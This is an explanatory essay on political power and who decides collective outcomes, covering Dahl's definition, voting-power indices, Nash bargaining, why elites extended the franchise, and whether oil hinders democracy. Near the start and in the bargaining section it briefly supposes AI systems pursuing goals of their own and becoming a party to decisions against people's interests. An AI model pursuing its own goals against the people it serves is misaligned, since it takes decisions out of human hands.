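# Political power and who makes collective decisions

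## What does it mean to have power over a collective decision?

Political power, in its simplest sense, is the ability to get one's way when a group has to settle on a single course of action. A country sets one tax rate, signs or refuses a given treaty and draws its border in one place, while the people who must live with the result want different things. One view is that a group's preferences shape the outcome to the extent that other people need the group, fear it or can be moved by it. This is a claim about who decides, and evidence about that does little to settle who ought to decide.

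Artificial intelligence has revived this question. Rulers and employers have so far needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given even people without a vote some leverage over them. AI systems that could do the work and the fighting would weaken that leverage. They might also pursue goals of their own, which would make them a new party to the decision.

### Power as the difference a party makes

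In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A as having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". Most later debate starts from this definition. Dahl gives the example of a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but he has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he sends them left or right at a junction where most would otherwise go straight on.

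Dahl measured power by how much it changes the probability that someone will do something. In one example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. His professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is the second probability minus the first, or 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat had not changed the probability, the professor's power would be zero.

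That figure holds only for this professor, this threat and this book. Dahl wanted any statement about power to specify its base (here the right to fail a student), the means of using the base (the threat) and the scope (holiday reading, but not Jones's choice of friends). Power is hard to compare. Dahl could get ten students to stay in town for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say which had more power, because there is no valid way to put different acts by different numbers of people on one scale. Appearances can also mislead about who influences whom. Dahl imagined a company president whose staff instantly comply with every new policy. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand.

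For decisions that bind a whole group, a definition close to the political theorist Brian Barry's is more convenient. Barry, whose view Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund examine in *Power and Luck*, took power to be the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants and to overcome resistance. Someone can have this ability without ever using it. Influence is the actual effect of a group's preferences on an outcome, by whatever route. Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably, but the difference matters for people who depend on someone else's goodwill. If a king opens his granaries because the distress of hungry peasants moves him, the peasants have influence, but they have no power if they could have done nothing had he refused.

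Peasants who can stop ploughing or march on the palace have leverage, meaning they can withhold something or do harm when others ignore them. A group's means of resistance are the particular ways it can make a decision hard to impose: strike, refusal, flight, protest, revolt and war. The psychologist John French included resistance in his definition of power. In his model, which Dahl cites, A's power over B is the greatest force A can exert on B minus the greatest resisting force B can mobilise.

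### Agendas and wants

A researcher who measures power by recording who wins open disputes will miss cases where someone keeps a dispute from becoming public. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this objection in 1962. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes them as ascribing power to anyone who "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts". Suppose the chair of a town council never puts the tenants' petition for rent control on the agenda. The landlords get their way without a vote, so the researcher would not record them as winners.

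Steven Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that the powerful can lead people to act willingly against what seem to be their own basic interests by shaping what they want, without coercing them or suppressing their petitions. The steel towns of northwest Indiana are a possible case. Residents and elected officials there supported the mills despite the damage to health, and treated the pollution as an annoyance. If the companies taught people to see it that way, they exercised the kind of power Lukes described. But residents who fully understood the risk and cared more about high wages would have behaved the same way. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing what residents would have wanted if the companies had not tried to influence them, and that is hard to establish.

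Dahl's formula covers both additions, because the council chair and the persuasive employer each get people to act as they otherwise would not. The dispute is mostly about where to look for the evidence. But Bachrach and Baratz also allowed that a group may raise barriers unconsciously, and *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that they failed to distinguish covert control by somebody from a general bias in how a place does things. If the landlords did nothing, and the council simply never thought about rents, it seems odd to say the landlords had power. Lukes and Haglund take up the suggestion that such people may just be lucky, getting what they want without trying. The distinction matters in practice because a lucky group can lose everything when other people's preferences change, and has no way to stop them.

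### A vote that could never change the result

Power can be tested more cleanly in voting bodies, because the rules fix the result of every possible combination of votes. Formal power comes from rules, such as those that grant a vote, an office or a legal right, while effective power comes from numbers, wealth, arms, organisation or being needed, whatever the rules are. The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the six-country forerunner of the European Union, is a standard example of how little formal power a vote may give.

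The founding treaty (United Nations, 1958) gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, for a total of 17. Where the treaty called for a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, the Council could adopt a measure with 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could not affect the result in these cases, because it would matter only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, and each of them had an even number.

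1. One extra vote turns defeat into adoption only if the votes already in favour come to exactly 11.
2. The other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes. All of these are even numbers.
3. Even numbers always add up to an even number, so the other five could muster 10 votes or 12 but never 11.
4. With 10 or fewer the measure failed even if Luxembourg joined in. With 12 or more it passed without Luxembourg.

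The American jurist John Banzhaf devised a general measure of this power in 1965. For each member, we count the ways the others could vote that would make that member decisive, meaning that its own vote settles whether the proposal passes. With five other members, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations to check. Dividing each member's count by the total of all members' counts gives its Banzhaf index, so the values for all members add up to 1.

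| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Decisive cases out of 32 | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 5/21, or 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 3/21, or 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side quite often. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, go through all 64 ways the six members could vote. France gets the result it voted for in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. A member whose vote has no effect still succeeds half the time, by luck. L. S. Penrose, who had most of Banzhaf's idea in 1946, removed the effect of luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting one. This gives 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and 0 for Luxembourg, which are also the chances that each would be decisive if all the members voted by tossing coins.

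Penrose measures voting power in absolute terms, whereas Banzhaf measures each voter's share of the total, which doesn't show how much power the voter has. In a committee of three, each member holds a third of the voting power under both majority rule and unanimity. But as Felsenthal and Machover point out, each member's chance of being decisive is one half under majority rule and only one quarter under unanimity.

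Textbooks tend to describe Luxembourg as powerless from 1958 to 1972. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this claim is too broad, even under the formal rules. Where the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, the 12 votes needed for a decision had to come from at least four members. Germany, France and Italy together had 12 votes but needed a fourth member, and Luxembourg's vote could be decisive in that one case. Every member also had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965.

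Luxembourg could have gained power by voting in a bloc. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already had an economic union, Benelux, and had often acted together. Suppose they settled their position by two votes out of three and then cast all five of their Council votes together. Luxembourg would be decisive inside the bloc half the time, and the bloc would be decisive in the Council three times in eight, whenever exactly two of the three large states were in favour. Luxembourg's power would then be 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, the same as Belgium's, under the same 12-vote rule that meant its separate vote could never change the result. The paper assumes bloc voting as a plausible reading of the history and does not document it vote by vote, so 3/16 is the power Luxembourg could have had.

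The events of 1965 and 1966 are better evidence of effective power. France boycotted the Council's meetings in a dispute with its partners over British admission, farm prices and the budgetary powers of the European Parliament. It could not have blocked a Commission proposal by votes alone once the transitional veto lapsed, since the other five members held 13 of the 17 votes, but staying away gave it leverage. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks that followed and proposed a compromise under which negotiations would continue until everyone could accept the result whenever a decision touched a member's vital interests. This gave each member an informal veto. Luxembourg, whose vote was worthless, was therefore without a veto for hardly a month after the transitional one lapsed.

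### Bargaining from unequal fallbacks

Banzhaf's count suits a bill that either passes or fails. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a rival measure in 1954, in which the winners divide a fixed prize and a voter's power is the share that voter can expect. The sociologist James Coleman replied in 1971 that most collective acts have their own consequences, which the winners cannot divide among themselves. That is true of a declaration of war, but budgets, harvests and territory can be divided, and the parties to such decisions often bargain without voting.

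The mathematician John Nash supplied the standard model of bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two parties can gain by agreeing, but they must agree on how to share the gain. Nash assumed that both are rational, fully informed and equal in bargaining skill. The disagreement point is what each would have if they reached no agreement. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains over that point.

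Suppose that a weaker and a stronger party have 100 units to divide. Without a deal the weaker would have 35 and the stronger 40. Call the weaker party's share w, so that the stronger gets 100 − w. Nash's product is then

(w − 35) × (100 − w − 40) = (w − 35) × (60 − w),

which is largest when the two factors are equal, at w = 47.5. The stronger party gets 52.5. There is a quicker route to the same place. The two fallbacks add up to 75, so agreement creates 25 units that would not otherwise exist, and each party takes its fallback plus half of the 25. Bargaining power is equal here, in the sense that neither is the better haggler. The whole difference between the shares comes from the fallbacks.

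Three years later, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations where the parties can make threats, so that a party can change the disagreement point. Suppose the stronger party in the example could cut the weaker one's fallback from 35 to 5, perhaps by seizing its fields, without lowering its own fallback. The fallbacks would then add up to 45, and agreement would create another 55. Each party would get half of that, 27.5, on top of its fallback, so the weaker party would settle for 5 + 27.5 = 32.5 and the stronger would take 67.5.

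The parties have reached a voluntary agreement, and each does better under it than it would if talks failed. But the weaker party had 35 before it met the other, and now has 32.5. What a party had before contact is its pre-contact baseline, and the example shows why it is important to distinguish this from the disagreement point. The weaker party gains 27.5 relative to the disagreement point but loses 2.5 relative to the baseline, even though the two parties together are 25 units richer than before contact. A peaceful settlement that both sides sign is therefore poor evidence that contact has helped the weaker side.

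The same calculation applies to means of resistance. Suppose the weaker party would fight for its fields, and seizing them would cost the stronger party 10 units. The stronger party's fallback drops from 40 to 30, and the settlement moves to 37.5 and 62.5. This puts the weaker party back above its baseline without a fight. In this example, any cost above 5 units would do the same. At a cost of 30, carrying out the threat would hurt both sides equally, and the division returns to 47.5 and 52.5, the same as without a threat.

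All this assumes that the weaker party believes the threat. Once talks have failed, a party may have no reason to carry out its threat, particularly if doing so would hurt it too. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that the parties are bound to carry out the threats they choose. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, objects that this commitment is in principle voluntary, and extends the model so that the parties choose whether to make it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for them than in Nash's one-off encounter. Neighbouring states, or a government and its population, look more like the repeated case.

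Promises have the same weakness as threats, and in politics this may matter more. A commitment problem arises when a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. It may sincerely mean the promise, but it will later be able to get more, and no court or army above the parties can make it keep its word. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model uses this problem to explain why elites extended the vote. Any bargain between people and AI systems that are still growing more capable faces the same problem.

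The earlier figures show how such a problem can leave both sides worse off. Suppose that the 100 units are available every year, and that the weaker party gets 47.5 in the first year if it deals with the stronger party. Dealing exposes its fields, so from the second year on it can expect only 32.5. If it refuses to deal, it has a safe 35 every year. Either choice gives it 210 units over six years, and refusing gives it more over any longer period. A binding promise of 47.5 a year would leave both sides better off than a refusal, but the stronger party has no way to make one.

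## Did excluded groups win the vote because they were costly to refuse?

An elite facing a revolt has the same trouble making believable promises as the stronger party in the bargaining example. It can offer the poor money to go home, but once they have gone it has little reason to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that this is why several European elites gave more people the vote, although they would rather have paid the poor. At least one of the politicians involved gave a similar motive. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first great reform bill in 1831, told Parliament that he was reforming "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that nobody was more firmly against universal suffrage than he was.

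### Why money was not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that does not. Each year goes as follows.

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt this year. In many years they are not, perhaps because they are unorganised.
2. The elite either extends the vote or keeps power. If it keeps power, it sets the tax that pays for transfers to the poor.
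3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the elite with nothing.
4. If there is no revolt and the poor have the vote, they set the tax themselves, since they are the majority.

Taxes have a ceiling even when the poor set them, because above a certain rate people move their capital into household production that the state cannot tax.

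Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which the poor get 40 and the elite 60. A revolt would permanently reduce output to 60 units a year, all of which would go to the poor. Taxes can move at most 25 units a year from the elite to the poor. Revolt is possible in one year out of four, and a unit next year is worth as much as a unit now.

| What happens | Poor, average per year | Elite, average per year |
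|---|---|---|
| No transfers and no revolt | 40 | 60 |
| Transfer of 25, only in years when revolt is possible | 46.25 | 53.75 |
| Transfer of 25 every year, secured by the vote | 65 | 35 |
| Revolt | 60 | 0 |

If the elite keeps power, it will pay only when it has to, so the poor will get 40 plus a quarter of 25, or 46.25 on average. Its offer would give them 65 in the crisis year, against 60 from a revolt, but by the end of the second year they can expect to be worse off than if they had revolted, so they revolt. With the vote they can take the 25 every year, which gives them 65, and they don't revolt. The elite is left with 35 rather than nothing. It would have kept 38 by promising the poor 22 a year for ever, which would have given them 62, but they had no reason to believe such a promise.

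The result depends on how often revolt is possible. If revolt is possible in a share q of years, a transfer paid only in those years gives the poor 40 + 25q on average, which reaches 60 when q is 0.8. An elite that faced a possible revolt in more than four years out of five could therefore prevent it by paying, without giving up power, because the poor would expect the payments to continue. Oddly, this means the best organised poor are the least likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state from Bismarck, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the franchise.

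The example assumes that the poor expect the elite to act the same way in every crisis. If the poor were sure of getting the vote in the next crisis, they might accept a transfer now and wait, but the elite would then be tempted to put them off again. Acemoglu and Robinson have since amended the paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, says the amendment concerns Proposition 1, which sets the threshold for q. The exact threshold therefore deserves less trust than the general point about promises.

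The German case also shows how hard the theory is to refute. Unless someone can separately measure how likely unrest was to return, the theory fits both unrest followed by votes and unrest followed by pensions. All German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but their parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. Acemoglu and Robinson reasonably decline to call this democracy, since the vote secures transfers only if elected representatives control the budget.

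In South Korea and Taiwan, rural people who were dangerous to refuse got land rather than political rights. Both governments feared that communism would spread from China, and around 1949 they began to redistribute farmland, half of it in South Korea and about a quarter in Taiwan. Neither country became a democracy until much later. Land is harder to take back than an annual payment, so redistributing it may have solved the commitment problem without the vote.

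The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, and restrictions introduced in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them. If the poor in the example expected to lose the vote, it would be worth little more to them than the temporary transfer. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that taking the vote away becomes harder once voters have formed parties. That seems right for Britain after 1884, but it means the vote needs some effective power behind it to work as a commitment.

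### Haystacks and the Reform Act

Acemoglu and Robinson support the model mainly with historians' accounts of four countries. The most detailed statistical test is in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015), which studies the British Reform Act of 1832. Before the Act, at most three per cent of the English population could vote. The Whig party wanted a limited reform and the Tories opposed it. The few Radical members wanted votes for all men, but they voted with the Whigs. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey, the Whig prime minister, then asked the king to call an election. It became in effect a referendum on reform, and the reformers won comfortably.

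Most of the Swing riots took place between the election in the summer of 1830 and the one in 1831. Landless farm labourers, mainly in the south and east of England, burned haystacks and broke threshing machines, and farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of each constituency's seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for how the constituency had voted in 1826 and for its economy, voting rules and patrons.

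In the simplest comparison, each additional riot nearby is associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots raised that share in the average constituency from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the actual rise, to 56.6 per cent, though by these figures it is closer to two fifths. When they instead compare constituencies that had at least two riots with similar ones that had one or none, the difference is about 14 percentage points.

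Riots might have broken out in places that were turning towards reform anyway. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck use the fact that the riots began in the village of Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. A constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks helps predict how many riots it had, and there is no obvious reason why it should otherwise have affected the election. This method gives 2.53 points per riot, about five times the first estimate. With nine or ten riots in the average constituency, that comes to some 24 points, which would mean that the reformers would have lost ground without the riots. That could be true, but the estimate is fragile, because distance from Sevenoaks predicts the riots only weakly once Aidt and Franck also allow for latitude and longitude.

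The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The riots do not predict how the same constituencies voted in 1826, in 1830 (before most of the riots happened) or in 1835. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference either, which suggests that voters were reacting to what they had seen themselves.

The rioters made reform harder to refuse, but they did not get the vote. The Act gave it to better-off householders and tenant farmers, and raised the electorate from two or three per cent of the English population to between four and six. Aidt and Franck think that voters feared an alliance between the labourers and radical politicians, and backed a reform that would satisfy the middle class and isolate the radicals. The labourers were mostly angry about wages and machines, and there is little sign that they had any organised view on Parliament. They changed a collective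 outcome, but hardly in a direction they had chosen, so they showed little power in the sense used here.

Aidt and Franck think this is only part of the explanation. The election was one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and the Whig leaders had wanted limited reform long before the riots. In their 2013 study of the voting on the Act, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, they also found some popular support for reform, so fear was probably not the only motive. They believe that Parliament would have reformed itself without the riots, but later than 1832.

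The Reform Act of 1867 is a better example of people getting what they asked for. By then reformers had national organisations, and one of them, the Reform League, called the political meeting that led to the Hyde Park riots of July 1866. The Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency.

### Unrest in other countries

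Unrest and reform may have a common cause, such as a slump that angers the public and also weakens the government. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, try to avoid this problem by using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution. In two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, suffrage reform was more likely after such events. Another version of *Workers of the world, unite!* reports little support for modernization theory, which holds that countries become democratic as they grow richer and better educated. A nearby revolution can frighten an elite, but it can also spread arguments for democracy or convince rulers that reform is inevitable, and it is hard to separate these effects with this method.

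In Africa, the corresponding evidence comes from droughts, which can set off riots. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a column by the same researchers in Naked Capitalism, estimates that drought-driven riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This effect is large, but the estimate depends on drought affecting democratic change mainly through riots. A drought can also ruin a government's finances or turn its own supporters against it.

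The widest count is Adam Przeworski's, from 2009. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) reports that he analysed 348 extensions of the franchise and found that they were more frequent after political unrest. This association across many countries does not show that elites gave the vote because they could not credibly promise money.

Daniel Treisman looked for that mechanism in every democratization from 1800 to 2015, about 270 cases after he excluded doubtful ones, and seldom found it. He checked the history of each case against five theories in which rulers choose to share power. The theory that fitted most often, a compromise between deadlocked groups, fitted 12 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on how he defined democratization, so the revolt model can have fitted no more than that. At least one of the five theories fitted in 22 to 39 per cent of cases. In 67 to 85 per cent, he found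 that rulers had lost control partly through their own mistakes.

Treisman's test is strict. A case fits the revolt model only if the protesters had economic demands, the reform extended the vote to the poor and led to more redistribution, and the protests then died down. The test also relies on one scholar's judgment of what a ruler could have done better, though an assistant who recoded 14 cases mostly agreed with him.

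His finding weakens the idea that elites bargain shrewdly more than the idea that excluded groups can impose costs. One of his examples is King Louis-Philippe of France, who underestimated the opposition in 1848, made no concessions until it was too late and lost his throne. Pressure from Parisian workers then led reluctant republican leaders to concede votes for all men. The king's mistake was to misjudge how dangerous the workers were. Other cases fit the idea of imposed costs less well. Argentina's General Galtieri started a war and lost it, and Chile's General Pinochet called a vote that he wrongly expected to win. Neither outcome depended mainly on what excluded groups could have done if refused the vote.

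### Elites with their own reasons

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that part of an elite may itself want a larger electorate. As Treisman summarises it, the argument depends on the difference between favours and public goods. A politician has to pay for a separate favour for each voter, whereas one drain or road serves everyone. Suppose that a town drain costs £10,000, and that a politician can win a person's vote either by building it or by handing over £1. With 1,000 voters, bribing them all is cheaper and nobody builds the drain, but with 50,000 voters, building the drain is much cheaper. People with money in a growing town might therefore vote to extend the franchise even if nobody was rioting.

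Government spending after the reforms does little to show whether this account or the threat of revolt explains them better. Only 40 per cent of English ten-year-olds were enrolled in school in 1870, three years after the second Reform Act, and by 1900 all of them were. Poor voters might demand schools, but schools are also the kind of public good that Lizzeri and Persico's reformers wanted. State pensions and health insurance look more like transfers won by the poor, but the Liberal government introduced them between 1906 and 1914, more than twenty years after the third Reform Act. In *Democratization and the size of government*, Aidt and Jensen (2013) find that a wider franchise was associated with higher public spending per head in Western Europe. They also find a link with tax revenue, but doubt that it is causal.

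The timing of reform is more useful evidence. If the elite wanted reform for its own reasons, it should have passed it in quiet years too. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the Commons was largely hostile because it saw no need for reform while the country was calm. In 1866 Conservatives and right-wing Liberals defeated another bill. An economic slump and the Hyde Park riots followed, and in 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, who had led the Conservative opposition to that bill, passed a more radical one. Such a sharp reversal within a year is hard to explain by the growth of cities, though that may have made drains and schools more valuable by then.

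Disraeli might also have hoped that the new voters would vote for his party in gratitude. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because the Act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. The party lost the next election, though that does not show what it had hoped for when it passed the Act. The Conservatives did have a selfish reason to act, because the Liberals might otherwise have passed a reform that was worse for them. By passing their own, they limited how many seats moved from the counties to the boroughs. On this evidence, party interest affected the terms of the reform more than its timing, which owed more to popular pressure.

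The patronage argument has little support outside Britain. Treisman finds that it fits only one or two per cent of democratizations and reports that Przeworski found weak or no statistical evidence for it.

### Votes for women

British women won the vote in two stages, the first in early 1918, during the First World War, and the second in 1928. Before the war, the suffragettes had destroyed letter boxes, cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations. One of their leaders, Emmeline Pankhurst, said that Parliament "never grants reform unless it is terrorised". Acemoglu and Robinson nevertheless think the campaign never seriously threatened revolution, and they attribute the reform mostly to changing social values. They do not see this as a problem for their theory, because giving women the vote has little effect on how much the rich pay to the poor, so the elite had less reason to resist.

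This is plausible, but it limits the theory to class. Elites having little to lose also cannot explain when women got the vote. French women waited until 1945, nearly a century after France first gave all men the vote, while women in Germany and Sweden got it together with the mass of men around the end of the First World War. If the French elite had so little to lose by letting women vote, something else must have caused the delay.

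War work might be part of the answer, since employers and governments needed women more while men were away fighting. But French women did such work in the First World War and did not get the vote when it ended, while Swedish women won the vote although their country did not fight. Treisman leaves women's suffrage out of his definitions of democracy because he thinks its causes were probably different, so his count, like the model, omits the largest excluded group in most countries. In Britain, at least, women seem to have influenced the decision partly by changing the minds of people who could have kept refusing them.

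### Soldiers and the vote

A government may also need excluded people as soldiers. The sociologist Max Weber thought that democracy had triumphed in Europe because elites needed ordinary people to fight and so had to arm them. In Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's 2008 version of this argument, as Treisman describes it, political rights give the poor a reason to fight and, afterwards, to put their weapons away. A government at war can promise its soldiers land or pensions, but here too it has less reason to keep its promise once there is peace and it needs them much less. The vote is harder to withdraw. It also gives the elite less reason to fear the many poor men it has just trained to fight.

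The statistical evidence that war led governments to extend the vote is mixed. Aidt and Jensen found some signs that war triggered suffrage reform in Europe, whereas Przeworski, according to Treisman, found weak or no evidence that governments extended the franchise to get people to fight. Conscription alone was not enough to produce democracy. Prussia relied on conscripts for most of the nineteenth century but kept a voting system that gave the rich far more weight by dividing voters into three classes according to the tax they paid. Britain extended the vote in all three of its nineteenth-century reform acts without a conscript army.

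Germany and Sweden suggest that fear of unrest did more than the need for soldiers to bring about the reforms at the end of the First World War, although these reforms look like better evidence for Weber. German democracy arrived in 1918 and 1919, when the army had collapsed and some of its units were in revolt. The old elite could no longer use these men to win the war and was afraid of what they might do at home. Sweden had stayed neutral, so it had no returning soldiers to reward. Its Conservatives gave way in 1918 after an economic crisis and a wave of workers' protests, with revolutions in Russia and Germany as a warning.

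It is also hard to tell whether conscription made the rich pay more tax. Acemoglu and Robinson note that British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and that they fell increasingly on the better off. But those sixty years include both a world war fought with conscripts and several extensions of the vote. The figures they cite for Sweden show no redistribution before 1920 and a sharp rise afterwards. Sweden had not fought in the war, so the vote or the unrest behind it is a more likely cause than the need for soldiers, though this is only one country.

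If the vote works as a commitment, it should outlast the need for soldiers, and so far it has. Britain, France and the United States have all ended conscription since the Second World War, and none narrowed the franchise as a result. This is a weak test, because governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, which might not be true in a country with automated armies and workplaces. High taxes on top incomes may be less durable than the vote. Top rates fell steeply in Britain and the United States in the decades after conscription ended, which would make sense if the need for soldiers had helped keep them high. But capital had also become more mobile by then, and many economists and politicians had turned against high rates, so the timing alone does not show why rates fell.

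## Does being needed protect a group?

Being needed is not enough to protect a group. Governments need soldiers only now and then, but they need taxes and food every year. Some taxpayers and farm workers gained a say in government, but others who were just as necessary became serfs.

### Taxes in exchange for a say

A medieval king who wanted money from a wool merchant had to be more careful than one who wanted it from a farmer, because the merchant could ship his wool and silver abroad. *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) draws on the history of parliaments in Western Europe to argue that governments in this position give taxpayers some control over policy in exchange for more willing payment. On this argument, the king's need for money starts the bargaining, but taxpayers may get better terms if their assets are easier to move. The farmer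 may therefore get worse terms than the merchant even if the king needs his tax just as much, because he can't move his land.

The political scientist Margaret Levi argued more broadly in 1988 that rulers take as much revenue as they can, within limits set by their bargaining power, the cost of collecting taxes and how much they care about future revenue. English kings had to ask Parliament for most new taxes, while French kings, from the fifteenth century, could levy their main direct tax without asking a national assembly, partly because they exempted most nobles from it. The English state eventually collected more per head than the French one, which makes sense if people pay more readily when they have some control over the spending. French peasants had no such control, even though they paid most of the direct tax and the king depended on their money.

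### States that do not need taxes

Rentier states offer a test of the argument because their rulers need little from most of the population. These states get most of their income from sources such as oil rents, and producing oil takes few workers. If people get their influence from paying taxes, they should have less of it in a rentier state.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) looked for this pattern in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He allowed for its earlier score, its income, its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil dependence at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s was associated with a democracy score 1.5 points lower. Other minerals had a similar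 effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money from it goes mostly to private owners.

Taking taxes into account reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by only 17 per cent. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic a year later, but the link faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, and countries with higher government spending became less democratic. Ross quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

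Countries with oil may also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. The monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, for example, might have stayed undemocratic without it. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. Of the 53 countries reliant on oil or minerals that they examined closely, eight might have become less democratic because of their resources, 19 seemed to have become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross had already reported in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance in a comparison of this kind, although so did every other variable in his model except income and a country's earlier democracy score.

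Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used Haber and Menaldo's data but reached a different conclusion, mainly because they treated the years after 1980 separately. No country produced much oil before 1918, and in poorer producing countries foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

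Andersen and Ross also object to comparing oil producers only with their own pasts. Suppose an oil producer's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while the score of a similar country without oil rises from 20 to 50. The oil producer has fallen 20 points behind, but a comparison with its own past shows only its 10-point gain.

Their estimate of the size of the effect is less certain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years, but if it came in 1984, by 4.7 points. They admit they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, and other researchers who reanalysed the period after 1980 did not find the result robust.

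Countries whose oil is running down are perhaps more informative. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production per head had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among these countries. In the 27 countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP in ten years. Pro-democracy protests also increased. Rulers who were short of oil money may have had to give more attention to taxpayers, though the study does not show that they replaced the lost money with taxes. They may instead have been unable to go on buying off their opponents.

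Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross (2015) had reached the same conclusion about authoritarian governments in a review of the field. Using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, Wiens, Poast and Clark found in *The Political Resource Curse* that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic.

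Countries that are already democratic when they find oil seem safer. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had oil shocks with similar ones that did not, and finds long-run harm to democracy in most cases, but not where it was strong beforehand. Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, is a recent case. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, trace the threats to its democracy to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and to politicians' weak commitment to democracy. They find little evidence that oil has made a coup more likely.

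Even the link between oil and authoritarian rule may partly reflect which countries have survived. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, warn that a cause under study can also affect which states survive to be counted. If some small Gulf monarchies stayed independent because they had oil, oil and monarchy would be correlated among today's countries even if oil had never helped a monarch stay in power.

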